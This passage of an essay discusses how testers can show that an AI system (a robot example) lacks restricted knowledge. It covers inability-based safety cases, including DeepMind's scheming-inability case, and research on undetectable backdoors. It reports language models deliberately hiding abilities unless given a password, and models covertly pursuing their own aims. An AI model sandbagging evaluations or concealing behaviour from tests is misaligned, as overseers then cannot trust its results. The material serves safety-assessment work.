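None of these models learned by exploring, so we can't tell from them how large the problem would be for a curious agent. The robot's testers could make their controls more realistic by planting the content where new robots would encounter it as the real robot would have. They could put harmless furniture in another room, set the curiosity bonus to zero there, and let the new robots explore the building. These robots would then learn about that room only from accidental visits and glimpses through doors, mixed with a great deal of permitted experience.

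The drawback is that the testers wouldn't know which robots had learned anything, so a negative result might only mean that there was nothing to find. Driving a robot around the room for 50 episodes would settle that, but the content would no longer resemble what a robot absorbs by accident. Taylor and colleagues could check their language models because each one that was hiding ability had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when the prompt contained a password, but a robot that has learned by accident has no password. The testers could use both kinds of control and treat the detection rate from the deliberately trained robots as an optimistic estimate.

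### Arguments from inability

AI developers have the same problem when they use test results to justify releasing a model. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for treating a system as acceptably safe in a particular use. Some safety cases rely on an inability argument, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as one that aims to prove a model couldn't perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. The evidence is usually negative results on tests of dangerous capabilities, and these are informative only if the model did its best. "The robot has no residual knowledge of room 10" is a similar claim about knowledge.

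*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) set out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small piece of that argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expect to be very hard to achieve.

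Even if the misses were independent, four negative results for the robot would fall short of that standard, because they leave 98.5% confidence that the knowledge is absent. If an argument had seven components at that level, confidence in the whole argument would be about 90%. If each component were instead at 87.5%, as when the misses share a cause, it would be about 39%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better. The calculation for room 10 shows why those arguments would need to have different ways of failing.

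In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need to be both very good at acting unnoticed and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If each claim of inability had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. The chance could be higher here because the evidence for both claims came from tests on simplified stand-in tasks, and a weakness in that method could undermine both.

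*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about four person-months on the case. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison in Bayes' rule. They declined to publish numbers, partly because the pieces of evidence weren't independent. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't reliably do the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

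In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later tried adapting the DeepMind case for a fictional robotics company. They recommend listing every simplification that an argument relies on and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. Independence is one such simplification in the sealed-room calculation. It accounts for the difference between 1.5% and 12.5%, so the designers shouldn't assume it without evidence.

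In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize recent AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer can't find problems at the time of release. They point out that aerospace engineers rely on decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and that tests are only one part of their argument for safety. By that standard, the robot's designers would need to show both that tests found no restricted knowledge and how they kept restricted content out of its training.

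### A bound on effort

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect, so even many negative results from such tests cannot rule it out.

This rules out a general-purpose test that would prove any model clean, but it has little bearing on knowledge that a robot picked up by accident, which nobody designed to be undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that the 2022 result for testers who can inspect the whole model covers only specific training algorithms.

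Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a partial reply for hidden behaviour that enters a model only through its training labels. If ordinary training could teach the model which inputs trigger the behaviour, a defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, so the proof doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know whether any hidden behaviour exists.

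In practice, designers seldom need proof that knowledge is absent. They may only need good evidence that nobody could recover it with less than a stated amount of effort, much as manufacturers rate a safe by how long it withstands a burglar with particular tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, which supports a claim of this kind. This is weaker than claiming that the model doesn't know, but testers can check it much more directly.

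Designers have to choose how much effort a test should include. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing models with about as much extra training, prompting and computation as a motivated bad actor would use. It acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

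The never-exposed control is a natural reference point for residual knowledge. Suppose the control needs 1,000 training steps to learn its way around room 10, and the tested robot needs 900 to reach the same level by the fastest method the testers tried. Anyone who wanted a robot that knew the room would save only 100 steps by starting with the tested one, and the designers might accept that. They would still need to search hard for faster methods, because an untried method might take fewer than 900 steps.

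Computation alone also doesn't fully describe a tester's effort. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration of the right task restored the hidden ability in every model that was concealing it, while training on demonstrations of other tasks was ineffective. A tester who used a lot of computation but the wrong demonstrations could have reported strong resistance. The designers should therefore state which methods and data the testers used as well as how much computation, and give the claim an expiry date. If someone later publishes a way to recover knowledge with less effort, the designers would have to try it on the robot and its controls before relying on the old figure.
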